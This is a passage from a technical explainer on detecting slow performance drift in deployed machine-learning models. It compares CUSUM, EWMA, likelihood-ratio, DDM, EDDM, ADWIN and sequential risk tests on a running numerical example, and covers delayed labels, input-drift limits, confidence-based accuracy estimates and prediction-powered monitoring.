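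## Which methods detect slow drift when labels are available?

In the running example, the fixed 3σ limit uses one day's data at a time and typically raises its first alarm on day 61. Methods that combine data from many days can raise it about three weeks sooner, but label noise limits further improvement.

### How long a slow drift stays hidden

Suppose the operator knows the launch error r₀ exactly, the true error rises by a every day, and the daily readings x_t have independent noise with standard deviation σ. The operator adds up the excesses x_t − r₀, giving each day a weight. The drift stands out most when the weights are proportional to the expected rise, so that day 40 counts four times as much as day 10. After T days, the expected value of this weighted sum, in units of its own standard deviation, is

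(a/σ) × sqrt(1² + 2² + … + T²) ≈ (a/σ) × sqrt(T³/3).

It reaches 3 when

T = (27σ²/a²)^(1/3).

For the example model, T is about 46 days, when the true error is 8.9%. No other weighting is expected to reach 3σ sooner.

If the operator has no separate measurement of the launch error, they must estimate both the starting level and the slope from the same readings. T³/12 then replaces T³/3, and the wait grows to about 74 days, four weeks longer than with a good measurement at launch.

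Because T is proportional to a^(−2/3), a drift ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to detect, or about 215 days. By then the error has risen by only 0.43 points, compared with 0.93 points for the faster drift. But at 10,000 outputs a day, the slower drift has produced about 4,600 extra wrong outputs before it is detected, and the faster one about 2,100. Halving T would take eight times as many labels a day.

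Repeated testing adds to the delay. A single 3σ test on day 46 has a 0.135% chance of a false alarm, but an operator who doesn't know when a drift will start has to test every day. Dividing that 0.135% equally among a year of daily tests would raise the limit to about 4.5 standard errors and T to about 60 days. This correction is stricter than necessary because successive tests share most of their data.

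Most charts are instead set to allow more false alarms. A chart that averages one every 740 days has roughly a 6% chance of a false alarm in the first 46 days. Allowing false alarms at this rate can bring its average detection delay below 46 days.

### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

The CUSUM chart adds up small excesses over the reference:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − r₀ − k).

The CUSUM statistic C_t starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when C_t exceeds a limit h. Subtracting an allowance k each day keeps the sum near zero while the model performs normally. Operators usually set k to half the size of the change they most want to detect. Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, cite proofs that CUSUM is optimal when the actual change is exactly the size k was chosen to detect. These proofs don't cover drift, because the size of the change varies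 over time.

With k = 0.5σ and h = 4.77σ, a healthy model sets off a false alarm about once in 740 days, the same rate as a 3σ limit on normally distributed readings. In the running example, the error takes 30 days to rise above the allowance. Without noise, the excesses would take another 24 days to add up to h, so the alarm would sound around day 54.

With noise, the average alarm comes earlier, because a few high readings can raise the sum early. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reproduces delays that Gan calculated in 1992 for a chart with k = 0.25σ and h = 8σ, which has almost the same false-alarm rate. The average delay was 52 periods for a drift of 0.01σ per period and 35 for 0.02σ. The example model drifts by 0.0165σ a day, so interpolation gives about 39 days. The model's true error would then be 8.8%, compared with 9.2% when the fixed daily limit typically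 triggers an alarm.

The Page–Hinkley test is a close relative of CUSUM that needs no launch measurement. It replaces r₀ with x̄_i, the average of all readings up to day i:

m_t = Σ (x_i − x̄_i − k), summed over days 1 to t.

The alarm sounds when m_t rises more than h above its lowest earlier value. If the drift starts on the first day, the running average rises half as fast as the error, so the test measures only half the drift. With the same k and h and no noise, the alarm comes on day 95 instead of day 54. If the drift starts after a year of stable readings, the running average hardly moves at first, and the alarm comes 57 days into the drift.

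### Exponentially weighted averages and trend charts

The exponentially weighted average discussed earlier as a moving reference can also detect slow drift if the operator compares it with a fixed reference. The chart starts the average z_t at r₀ and raises an alarm when it exceeds

r₀ + Lσ × sqrt(λ/(2 − λ)).

Here λ is the weight of the newest reading, L sets the false-alarm rate, and the square root reflects how much averaging reduces the noise. When the true error rises steadily, z_t lags behind it by a constant amount, so z_t must eventually cross the fixed limit.

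Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991), in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*, studied the EWMA chart alongside CUSUM and Shewhart charts. Knoth, in *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*, reproduces their delays for a drift of 0.0178σ per period, which is close to the example's rate. The EWMA chart took an average of 38 periods to signal with λ = 0.133 and 49 with λ = 0.5. At the example's rate, the delays would be about 40 and 51 days.

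The next table gives average delays from a 2009 comparison, which Knoth reproduces. Every chart has about 1,730 periods between false alarms. The drift in the example falls between those in the second and third rows.

| Drift per period | CUSUM, k = 0.25σ | CUSUM, k = 0.75σ | Weighted average, λ = 0.035 | Weighted average, λ = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001σ | 231 | 317 | 215 | 297 |
| 0.01σ | 57 | 69 | 56 | 66 |
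| 0.05σ | 23 | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| 0.5σ | 6.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

A chart's setting matters more than its type. With a small allowance or λ, a chart detects slow drift sooner and fast drift slightly later. The delays roughly follow the a^(−2/3) rule. As drift slows from 0.01σ to 0.001σ, they grow by a factor of 3.9 to 4.6, compared with the 4.6 the rule predicts.

A likelihood-ratio chart for a linear trend avoids this choice of setting. Every day, it considers each possible start date τ and finds the slope that best fits the readings since then. Its statistic is the largest value, over all τ, of

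[Σ (i − τ)(x_i − r₀)]² / (2σ² Σ (i − τ)²),

where the sums run from day τ + 1 to today and the chart ignores downward trends. The weights i − τ are the best weights from the derivation above, so the chart in effect repeats that calculation for every start date.

According to the dissertation *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, the operator has to choose only the alarm limit. When the chart raises an alarm, it also estimates when the drift began and how fast it is. Engineers can compare the estimated start date with the record of software releases. When the change was a linear drift, this chart detected it sooner than a likelihood-ratio chart designed for sudden jumps, across a wide range of drift rates, and estimated the start date more accurately.

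*Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) compares five charts under drift: CUSUM, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), a generalized EWMA, and likelihood-ratio charts for jumps and for trends. The trend chart performed best overall when false alarms were extremely rare. At practical false-alarm rates, Zou, Liu and Wang recommend either the trend chart or the generalized EWMA, which gave balanced protection against drifts of different sizes. An earlier paper, *A generalized EWMA control chart and its comparison with the optimal EWMA* (Han and Tsung, 2004), showed that the generalized EWMA beats the best ordinary EWMA for sudden shifts of any size, again as false alarms become extremely rare.

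In Han and Tsung's 2005 simulations, false alarms were about 870 periods apart. When a change leveled off at 0.125σ, a chart tuned to changes of 0.25σ detected it after 184 periods on average, a standard CUSUM after 325, and two likelihood-ratio charts after about 380. Han and Tsung explain that 870 periods is too short for their theoretical ranking to hold.

In the running example, choosing between the trend chart and CUSUM makes little difference. If the trend chart needs a limit of about 3.7 standard errors, as those likelihood-ratio charts did, then without noise it would raise an alarm around day 53, within a day or so of CUSUM.

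### DDM, EDDM and ADWIN

Machine-learning researchers have developed their own detectors, mostly to decide when to retrain a model that learns from a data stream. These detectors usually process one prediction at a time and estimate normal performance from the stream itself. *OPTWIN* (Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald, 2023) describes the main ones.

DDM (Drift Detection Method) tracks the error rate p_i over all i predictions since its last reset, and the standard deviation of that rate, s_i = sqrt(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). It stores the values p_min and s_min from the model's best point so far. The alarm sounds when

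p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 s_min.

DDM relies on the idea that a learning model's error should fall as it sees more data, so a clear rise means the data have changed. But p_i is the average error since the last reset, and a slow decline in performance raises it only half as fast as the current error. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald note that DDM does worse on slow, gradual changes.

EDDM (Early Drift Detection Method) instead tracks the distance between errors, which is the number of predictions from one error to the next. If p′ is the average distance and s′ its standard deviation, the alarm sounds when

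(p′ + 2s′) / (p′_max + 2s′_max)

falls below a threshold, commonly 0.9. The threshold takes no account of how many errors went into the average. EDDM starts testing after 30 errors, which the example model makes on its first day. An average of only 30 distances varies by about 17% through chance alone, so a lucky stretch at the start can set the maximum too high and cause a false alarm later.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results that grows while they look stable. It repeatedly divides the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of any two such parts differ by more than a limit ε, it raises an alarm and discards the older data. A common form of the limit is

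ε = sqrt((2/m) s² ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/δ′),

where s² is the variance of the results in the window and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ for parts with n₀ and n₁ results. The value δ′ is the accepted chance of a false alarm, reduced to allow for the many possible divisions.

Unlike a 30-day reference, ADWIN eventually detects any steady drift, because its window keeps growing until the drift is visible. In a steady rise, the means of the two halves of a W-day window differ by aW/2, while ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√W. The difference reaches ε when W is proportional to a^(−2/3), the same rule as for the best linear weighting. With a common default setting (δ = 0.002), the first alarm in the running example comes when the window reaches about 110 days.

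The next table shows how the time each detector takes to catch the example's drift depends on the history before the drift. It ignores noise, and it doesn't rank the detectors because their false-alarm rates differ.

| Detector | Days to alarm if drift begins at launch | Days to alarm if drift begins after a stable year |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM (k = 0.5σ, h = 4.77σ) | 54 | 54 |
| Weighted average (λ = 0.133) | 53 | 53 |
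| Page–Hinkley (same k and h as CUSUM) | 95 | 57 |
| DDM | 96 | 77 |
| EDDM (threshold 0.9) | 90 | 230 |
| ADWIN (δ = 0.002) | 110 | 67 |

When drift starts at launch, CUSUM and the weighted average do best because they have a separate launch measurement, while the other methods have to estimate normal performance from data that are already drifting. A stable year before the drift gives Page–Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN a reliable reference. It makes EDDM slower to detect the drift, because a year of normal distances between errors dilutes the new ones and EDDM's threshold doesn't tighten as data accumulate.

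ADWIN's alarms also give little information about the total decline. Each cut discards the oldest results, so by the end of the first year the window contains nothing from launch. At a typical alarm, the two halves of the window differ by about 1.1 points, although the model has lost 7.3 points over the year. To measure the total decline, the operator has to record the average level at every cut and add up the changes. DDM and EDDM need the same record because they reset after each alarm.

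### Tests of these detectors

Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald compared the detectors with their own, OPTWIN, which tests for changes in the average and variability of the errors. The table gives averages over 30 runs with gradual drift in a simulated stream of right and wrong predictions. ECDD is an exponentially weighted chart adapted to such streams.

| Detector | Delay, in predictions | False alarms per run |
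|---|---|---|
| ECDD | 117 | 5.4 |
| EDDM | 148 | 6.3 |
| OPTWIN (middle setting) | 278 | 0.1 |
| ADWIN | 280 | 16.3 |
| DDM | 365 | 0.4 |

Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald point out that a detector with many false alarms is more likely to raise an alarm early, so the short delays of ECDD and EDDM are weaker evidence of fast detection. All the delays are shorter than one day of labels in the running example. The drift was gradual only compared with a sudden jump, and the results don't apply to a decline that takes months.

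OPTWIN would probably do badly on such a decline. In these tests its window held at most 25,000 results, or 50 days of labels in the running example, and the error rises by only 1 point in that time. At its most sensitive setting, OPTWIN is guaranteed to detect only changes of at least a tenth of the standard deviation of past results, or about 2.7 points here. As the window moves forward, its older part includes more results from the decline, just as a 30-day reference does.

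The standard detectors did less well in an October paper on cloud computing, *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026). Miao, Yang and Cai trained a neural network to forecast server load at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, and then added artificial drift to 301 test steps. Each alarm from a detector triggered one small update of the network. On data from 301 machines, ADWIN and DDM never raised an alarm under gradual, sudden, recurring or mixed drift. Page–Hinkley raised one alarm in each case, and the forecasts were almost exactly as accurate as those of a network that was never updated.

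The small size of the drift explains much of this. Miao and colleagues rescaled the forecast errors to lie between 0 and 1 for ADWIN, and the drift raised them by about 5%, from roughly 0.50 to 0.525. A version of ADWIN that assumes only that values lie between 0 and 1 can detect a difference between two halves of 150 steps only if it is at least 0.2, so it would have needed dozens of times as many readings to detect this drift. DDM's formula is meant for right-or-wrong predictions and greatly overstates the noise in an error measurement that varies smoothly.

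This explanation doesn't fit the second dataset, from Alibaba's software containers. Sudden drift there raised the forecast error to several times its normal level, which should have been easy to detect, but ADWIN and DDM again raised no alarms. A fault in the settings or the rescaling seems more likely than a weakness in both methods. Page–Hinkley raised up to five alarms on this dataset. The updates that followed reduced the average error under sudden drift from 0.129 to 0.072 but increased it under gradual drift from 0.033 to 0.044.

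Miao and colleagues propose a simpler detector, which raises an alarm when the average of recent errors exceeds the average error on validation data. It clearly improved the forecasts, but partly because it triggered so many updates. On the machine data, updating every eight steps did better than the detector in three of the four kinds of drift, with about the same number of updates. On the container data, the detector did better than the fixed schedule in all four. The experiment is therefore good evidence for comparing current errors with a fixed, measured reference, but weaker evidence that the detector chose the right moments to update.

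The OPTWIN experiments support Gower-Winter and colleagues' objection to judging detectors by accuracy after retraining. ECDD raised over 150 false alarms per run on two of the synthetic datasets, yet it gave the best accuracy on both real-world datasets, where it detected the most drifts.

### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

The charts above eventually raise a false alarm even if the model never changes. The test that Podkopaev and Ramdas designed, with high probability, never does. If R_S is the model's error on the original data, R^(t) its average error over the first t cases since deployment, and ε_tol the tolerance, the two hypotheses are

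H₀: R^(t) ≤ R_S + ε_tol for every t,

H₁: R^(t) > R_S + ε_tol for some t.

Like the alarm rule from Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the test raises an alarm when a lower bound L_t on R^(t) exceeds an upper bound U on R_S by more than ε_tol. An ordinary confidence bound is enough for U, which the operator calculates only once. For L_t, which changes with every new label, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with high probability:

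P(R^(t) < L_t for some t) ≤ δ_T.

If the bound on R_S has a chance δ_S of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. With δ_T = 2.5%, the sequence needs a margin of a little over three standard errors, compared with about two for an ordinary bound.

An operator could instead use ordinary bounds and divide the accepted error among all the checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this and found these bounds looser than their own, because the correction does not account for how much successive checks overlap.

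Their method suits drift because it doesn't assume that the data stay the same after deployment, but the operator has to choose the right confidence sequence. The betting-based type was the tightest in small samples but requires a constant error rate, while the empirical-Bernstein type allows the error rate to change. In a simulation, the share of one class rose from 25% to 85%, in steps of 10 points every 200 cases. Only the empirical-Bernstein type was valid in this simulation, and it consistently detected the harmful increase in error. The simulated drift was still fast, since the whole rise would fit into three days of the running example's labels.

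The main weakness in detecting slow drift is the reliance on average error since launch. If a model is stable for a year and then declines at the example's rate, this average takes another 388 days to rise from 8% to 10%, by which time the current error is 15.8%. Statistical margins delay detection further.

As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does. Recently started tests include little data from the stable period. However, the guarantee is weaker because false alarms eventually occur. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1/δ time steps.

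The table gives approximate delays for the running example with a tolerance of 2 points and a launch measurement from 15,000 labels. The single test has a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the repeated tests have an average run length of at least 740 days.

| Method | Days to alarm if drift begins at launch | Days to alarm if drift begins after a stable year |
|---|---|---|
| One test, averaging since launch | 270 | 460 |
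| A new test every day | 200 | 200 |

These delays are much longer than CUSUM's 39 days, mainly because CUSUM responds to any lasting rise, while these tests need strong evidence that the error is more than 2 points above its original level, which isn't true until day 100. With only 1,000 labels at launch, the upper bound U rises by more than a point, which lengthens the delay for the single test in the first column to about 390 days.

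Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, apply another change-detection method to the same problem. For a sudden change, the expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in error. Zhang and colleagues adapt the risk test to use fewer labels.

### Is the deployed decision still good enough?

A model's error can rise even when the operator has no better option. In the earlier message-classifier example, the same classifier may still be the best one available after complaints become more common. Error can also stay constant while a much better model becomes possible.

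*Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, August 2026) proposes a test called RADAR for decisions that an organization calculates once and then keeps, such as how to divide a city into police zones. The test measures the gap Δ between the expected cost of the current decision and that of the best decision for present conditions. It raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that Δ exceeds a tolerance τ.

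The method first infers from the original decision how the organization weighed its goals, for example response time against officers' workload. It then uses half of the recent data to calculate a new decision with the same weighting, and uses the other half to compare how well the old and new decisions meet those goals under that weighting. Using separate data for the comparison prevents the new decision from looking better merely because it was calculated from the same cases.

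Zheng and colleagues tested RADAR on a simulated shop that divides its shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories, with product images representing customer demand. In one experiment, the kinds of clothing changed but total demand for each group did not, so the old division was still the best. At the largest shift, a general test for distribution shift raised an alarm in all 50 runs, and RADAR in only 6% of them. In another experiment, the best division changed while the cost of the old one stayed nearly constant. At the largest shift, RADAR detected the change in 68% of runs, while a test of the cost alone, which resembles Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, detected it in 4%.

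Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to the police zones that Atlanta used from December 2011 to March 2019. A standard change detector signaled at every check because the pattern of incidents was always changing. RADAR first signaled in June 2016, almost three years before the police department replaced the plan. The new plan reduced the imbalance in workload by 43%, so a better option existed by 2019. But nobody knows when the old plan became inadequate, and the date of the alarm depends on the 20% tolerance that the researchers chose.

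Zheng and colleagues also note that RADAR needs a correct formula for the cost of a decision, that a result without an alarm is inconclusive, and that the sequential version doesn't yet fully control for repeated testing. A simple equivalent for a deployed model would be to train a challenger on half of the recent labels and compare it with the current model on the other half. This test can show whether retraining would help, but it can't replace a limit on the error rate. If the task becomes harder for every available model, the challenger won't do better, and the current model will pass however high its error rate is.

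### Autocorrelation and seasonal changes

The delays and false-alarm rates given so far assume independent readings. Grading several outputs from the same conversation violates this assumption, since they tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose the 500 daily labels come from 50 conversations with ten outputs each, and outputs in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the daily error is then 1.9 times as large as the binomial formula predicts. A limit set at 3σ using that formula is actually at about 2.2σ, and a healthy model sets off a false alarm about every 68 days. Grading one output from each of 500 conversations avoids the problem.

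The true error can also stay high for several days, for example when a difficult topic is in the news for a week. This produces autocorrelation, meaning that high readings tend to follow other high readings. CUSUM is especially sensitive to autocorrelation because it adds up runs of high readings. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.3, the CUSUM described above raises a false alarm about every 100 days on average, instead of every 740. Autocorrelation may explain why Hong's CUSUM raised so many false alarms in the robot simulations.

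A risk test with randomly chosen labels is more robust because it only has to correctly estimate the average error since launch, which does rise if the true error is high for a week. Its guarantee still requires the random errors in the labels to be independent, so grading whole conversations would weaken it.

Control charts can instead follow the forecast errors, or residuals, of a time-series model, as in Tang's study of forecast recovery. *The generalized likelihood ratio test for statistical process control of autocorrelated processes* (Apley and Shi, 1999) applies a likelihood-ratio test to such residuals. Han and Tsung report that this test performed far better than Shewhart or CUSUM charts of the same residuals for various time-series models.

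The forecasts then partly follow the drift, which removes some of it from the residuals. This effect is called forecast recovery. With a correlation of 0.3 and a model fitted only to stable data, the residuals retain 70% of the slope, and the time to reach 3σ evidence rises from 46 to about 57 days. Less of the drift remains in the residuals as the correlation approaches 1.

Seasonal changes are a bigger problem. If a healthy model's error moves 1 point above and below its mean over a year, the CUSUM with k = 0.5σ accumulates about 23σ around the peak, nearly five times its alarm limit, so it would raise a false alarm every year. A risk test with a 2-point tolerance would not, since a 1-point cycle can't raise the average by more than 1 point. The test's long averaging delays detection but also protects against seasonal false alarms.

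An operator who doesn't know the seasonal pattern could estimate it together with the drift by fitting a starting level, a straight line and a yearly wave of unknown size and timing. But the line and the wave are hard to tell apart at first. In the running example, the estimated slope would be only about 1.4 standard errors above zero after six months. It would reach 3 standard errors after about 220 days, when the model's error would be 12.4%. Without the wave, it would reach that level after 74 days.

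## What can be detected when labels are late or missing?

The detection delays in the previous section assume that graders check each day's outputs the same day. In many applications, nobody knows the right answers that soon. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives examples: a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, a subscription service can count a customer as lost only after a period of inactivity, and a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan.

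If every label arrives D days late, every method that needs labels raises its alarm D days later. During those D days, a steady decline adds a × D to the error. The table assumes 10,000 outputs a day and shows the effect of late labels on CUSUM, which detects the running example's decline after about 39 days on average.

| Label delay | Average day of alarm | True error that day | Extra wrong outputs by then |
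|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 8.8% | 1,500 |
| 7 days | 46 | 8.9% | 2,100 |
| 37 days | 76 | 9.5% | 5,800 |
| 180 days | 219 | 12.4% | 48,000 |

The number of extra wrong outputs grows with the square of the time to the alarm. If labels arrive 37 days late, an alarm that would have come after 39 days comes after 76, and the number of extra wrong outputs nearly quadruples. A better detector can shorten the 39 days but not the wait for labels.

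The labels that arrive first are also a biased sample. A customer's complaint can reveal a missed fraud within days, but a payment counts as legitimate only after the dispute period ends. An error rate based on the earliest labels would therefore be far too high. The operator can compare payments of the same age, for example by tracking the share that customers dispute within seven days. This reduces the wait to a week, but the comparison is reliable only if customers keep reporting fraud at the same speed.

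Sometimes the model's own predictions change the labels. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes how clinicians give preventive treatment to patients a model rates as high-risk. If the treatment works, a correct warning gets recorded as a false alarm. Leaving out treated patients doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining patients mostly have low predicted risks. The paper shows that valid monitoring is still possible if we assume either that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics are comparable, or that the selection bias stays constant over time.

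### Changes that no label-free test can detect

Suppose a model decides whether refund requests meet a shop's policy. The shop then tightens the policy, but customers keep sending the same kinds of requests.

| | Policy unchanged | Policy changed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Same | Same |
| Model's answers and confidence | Same | Same |
| Error rate | 8% | 15% |

A test that uses only the requests and the model's outputs receives the same data in both cases, so it raises an alarm equally often. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it detects the change 5% of the time, however much data it has. Examining the model's internal activations doesn't help, because they also depend only on the request and the frozen weights.

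When P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not, unlabeled inputs alone can't reveal the change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) states that nobody can estimate performance on new unlabeled data without an assumption about the shift. A label-free method can work well when its assumption holds, but the unlabeled data alone are often not enough to check it.

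### Why input drift is a weak guide to performance

The most common substitute for labels is input-drift monitoring, which compares recent inputs with reference inputs using measures such as the population stability index (PSI) or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It relies on changes in the inputs to signal changes in performance. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) tested both measures on eight datasets. They easily detected the shifts but did not show when performance got worse, and they raised too many false alarms.

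*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, a November 2026 study of radio receivers, measures the problem more precisely. Before a base station can decode a phone's signal, it has to estimate how the surroundings have distorted it, so the phone sends known reference signals called pilots. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues simulated a neural network that makes this estimate under ten kinds of radio conditions, each at 13 signal strengths relative to noise.

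Their monitor withholds a quarter of the pilots and has the network reconstruct them from the rest. It then calculates

S = (mean squared difference from the received pilots) − (estimated noise variance).

The noise in the withheld pilots is independent of the reconstruction, so it adds its variance to the squared difference. Subtracting that variance leaves, on average, the network's actual error on the withheld pilots. Withholding the pilots is essential. When Darabi and colleagues scored the network and a standard method on pilots that both had already used, the standard method looked better in 39 of the 40 conditions where the network was more accurate.

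They compared this monitor with two detectors, one for input drift and one for activation drift (changes in the network's internal activations). They set all three to a 5% false-alarm rate under one reference condition. In the table, harmful windows have at least 1.5 times the reference error, and benign windows have at most 1.2 times.

| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in benign windows | Alarms in benign windows after averaging five windows |
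|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated error | 82% | 9% | 8% |
| Activation drift | 58% | 34% | 60% |
| Input drift | 38% | 31% | 53% |

The activation detector flagged 59% of windows from a condition that was absent from training but added negligible error. The input detector flagged 43% of windows from another benign condition and only 13% from one where the error was much higher. Averaging made the drift detectors worse on benign windows because the inputs really had changed, and more data gave stronger evidence of that harmless change.

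The study used only simulations, and its monitor works because the withheld pilots serve as labels. Few deployed models have a similar source of labels, although forecasting models do, because the true values soon arrive. The monitor also has to measure the right kind of error. When Darabi and colleagues used S to choose between the network and the standard method, 33% to 39% of data blocks failed to decode in one test, compared with 16% to 17% for the standard method alone. The network's errors were smaller overall, but more of them were of the kind that disrupts decoding.

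### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another approach estimates the error rate from the model's confidence. The simplest version uses average confidence as the estimated accuracy. Confidence-based performance estimation extends this idea to other metrics, such as precision. For example, if a fraud model flags ten payments and gives each a 70% probability of fraud, seven are expected to be fraudulent, so the estimated precision is 70%. Both methods need probabilities that are calibrated on the new data.

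*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes two other methods, both of which correct for poor calibration at launch. Difference of confidence treats a fall in average confidence as an equal fall in accuracy. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses labeled data to find a confidence cut-off where the share of outputs below it equals the known error rate. It then applies that cut-off to unlabeled data and uses the share below it as the estimate of the new error rate.

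Suppose graders check 1,000 outputs at launch and find 80 wrong, while the model's average confidence is 95%. The 80 least confident outputs, some right and some wrong, all have confidence below 0.70, so ATC uses 0.70 as its cut-off. By day 100, average confidence has fallen to 94.2%, and 950 of 10,000 new outputs (9.5%) are below the cut-off. The true error rate is now 10%.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated error | What must stay true |
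|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 100% − 94.2% | 5.8% | Average confidence equals accuracy |
| Difference of confidence | 8% + (95% − 94.2%) | 8.8% | The gap between confidence and accuracy is constant |
| ATC | 950 / 10,000 | 9.5% | The share below the cut-off equals the error rate |

If the decline came entirely from a change in P(Y|X), the three estimates would remain at 5%, 8% and 8%.

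*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) and found that it estimated model performance two to four times more accurately than earlier methods. This is probably because ATC only needs each score to be on the right side of the cut-off, so the exact probabilities matter less.

Newer evidence also favors ATC, at least for some shifts. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes a cardiac-imaging test with synthetic shifts. The estimates were off by 15.1 points on average with raw confidence, 14.4 with difference of confidence and 3.2 with ATC. Correcting confidence separately for each class reduced the error to 5.1 points for difference of confidence but barely changed it for ATC.

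Synthetic shifts may favor these methods, since confidence fell more on corrupted images than on new subtypes in experiments by Su and colleagues. On the benchmark where new subtypes cut accuracy to 60.7%, the difference-of-confidence method would have estimated 79.9%, about 19 points too high. An average error of 3.2 points is also large for slow drift, because the model in the running example takes 160 days to lose that much accuracy. A constant error would cancel when the operator compared one month with another, but the error may not stay constant.

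Two methods can make the estimates safer. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) counts inputs that are too far from the training data as errors and estimates accuracy from confidence only for the rest. Once late labels arrive, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) checks calibration by comparing average confidence with accuracy in groups of outputs with similar confidence. This check can show that last month's estimates were too optimistic, but it can't confirm this month's estimates while their labels are missing.

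### Reproducing a shift on old labeled data

Confidence methods use the live data directly, while counterfactual model testing recreates current conditions on older data whose labels are already known. Recreating those conditions requires knowing why the inputs changed, because the same change can affect performance differently depending on its cause.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* illustrates this with a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because subscribers are listening less, which means they are more likely to leave. It can also fall because a failed join between two database tables replaces their listening counts with zeros, which doesn't change their risk of leaving.

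Existing methods usually assume one cause of change. Importance weighting gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones, which suits a change in the population. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and copies the old labels, which suits a fault in how the system records the same people. In the music example, importance weighting misestimated the F1 score by 0.01 when behavior changed and by 0.16 when the join failed. Optimal transport misestimated it by 0.41 when behavior changed and by 0.05 when the join failed.

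The proposed method reproduces both kinds of change in three steps:

1. Use pipeline records, such as failed joins or the age of stored data, to identify faults, then introduce the same faults into the old labeled records.
2. Reweight those records so that the features the faults did not affect match the current population.
3. Run the model on the altered records and score it against the known labels.

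The resulting score, V(G, M), estimates performance with the current population G and the current pipeline M. To estimate what a repair would gain, the operator restores one part of the pipeline to its original state and runs the test again:

gain from repair j = V(G, M with part j repaired) − V(G, M).

The researchers added simulated faults to real datasets. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the faults removed some data.

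| Method | Twelve benchmark datasets | Subscriptions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since launch | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Reproduce both changes | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

The combined method was usually the best, but assuming no change was slightly more accurate for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data.

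A 12-week simulation of the subscription model, with labels arriving 37 days late and five faults, shows how the repair estimates could help. In week 6, the join that supplies user profiles failed for many users, but fixing it would have helped little. Fixing a fault in the payment data that looked smaller would have helped the most. In week 9, the test correctly identified a change of currency units as the most valuable fault to repair. Without the population weights, it estimated that this repair would do slight harm.

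The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the actual rate of departures nearly doubled. The cause is unknown, but the method could not have reproduced a change in how often similar users leave, because it takes that rate from the old data. In most experiments, the researchers also specified which faults were present. The method's error rose when some faults went unidentified, which would be common in a real pipeline.

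### Combining a few true labels with many model-made ones

With even a few current labels, the operator no longer has to make an untestable assumption about the shift. The prediction-powered risk monitoring of Zhang and colleagues combines a small number of true labels with many labels from another model. Let u be the true loss on an output and ũ the loss according to the model-made label. On a day with n outputs that have both labels and N that have only the model-made one, the estimated error is

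R̂ = mean(u) + η [mean of ũ over the N outputs − mean of ũ over the n outputs].

The number η controls how much the estimate relies on labels made by a model. Suppose people find 42 errors in a sample of 500, or 8.4%. An automated grader marks 10.8% of the same sample as wrong, but 10.2% of the other 9,500 outputs, so the sample probably has a slightly higher error rate than the rest. With η = 0.5, the estimate falls to 8.4% + 0.5 × (10.2% − 10.8%) = 8.1%.

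The grader in this example marks too many outputs as wrong, but that doesn't bias the estimate, because both means of ũ contain the same bias and their difference is zero on average. This holds for any grader, as long as the labeled outputs are a random sample from the same period and the operator sets η using only earlier data.

A better grader reduces the noise. With the best η, the variance of the estimate is

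(σ_u² / n) × [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)],

where σ_u² is the variance of the true loss u and ρ is its correlation with ũ. The next table applies this to the running example with 10,000 outputs a day. The last column uses the earlier formula for when the expected evidence of drift reaches three standard errors.

| Human labels per day | Automated grader | Noise in the daily estimate | Days to 3σ evidence |
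|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | 1.21 points | 46 |
| 500 | Catches 70% of errors, flags 5% of correct outputs | 1.00 points | 41 |
| 500 | Catches 90% of errors, flags 2% of correct outputs | 0.71 points | 32 |
| 100 | None | 2.71 points | 79 |
| 100 | Catches 90% of errors, flags 2% of correct outputs | 1.52 points | 54 |

With the better grader, an operator could cut human grading by 80% and wait only about a week longer than with 500 labels and no grader.

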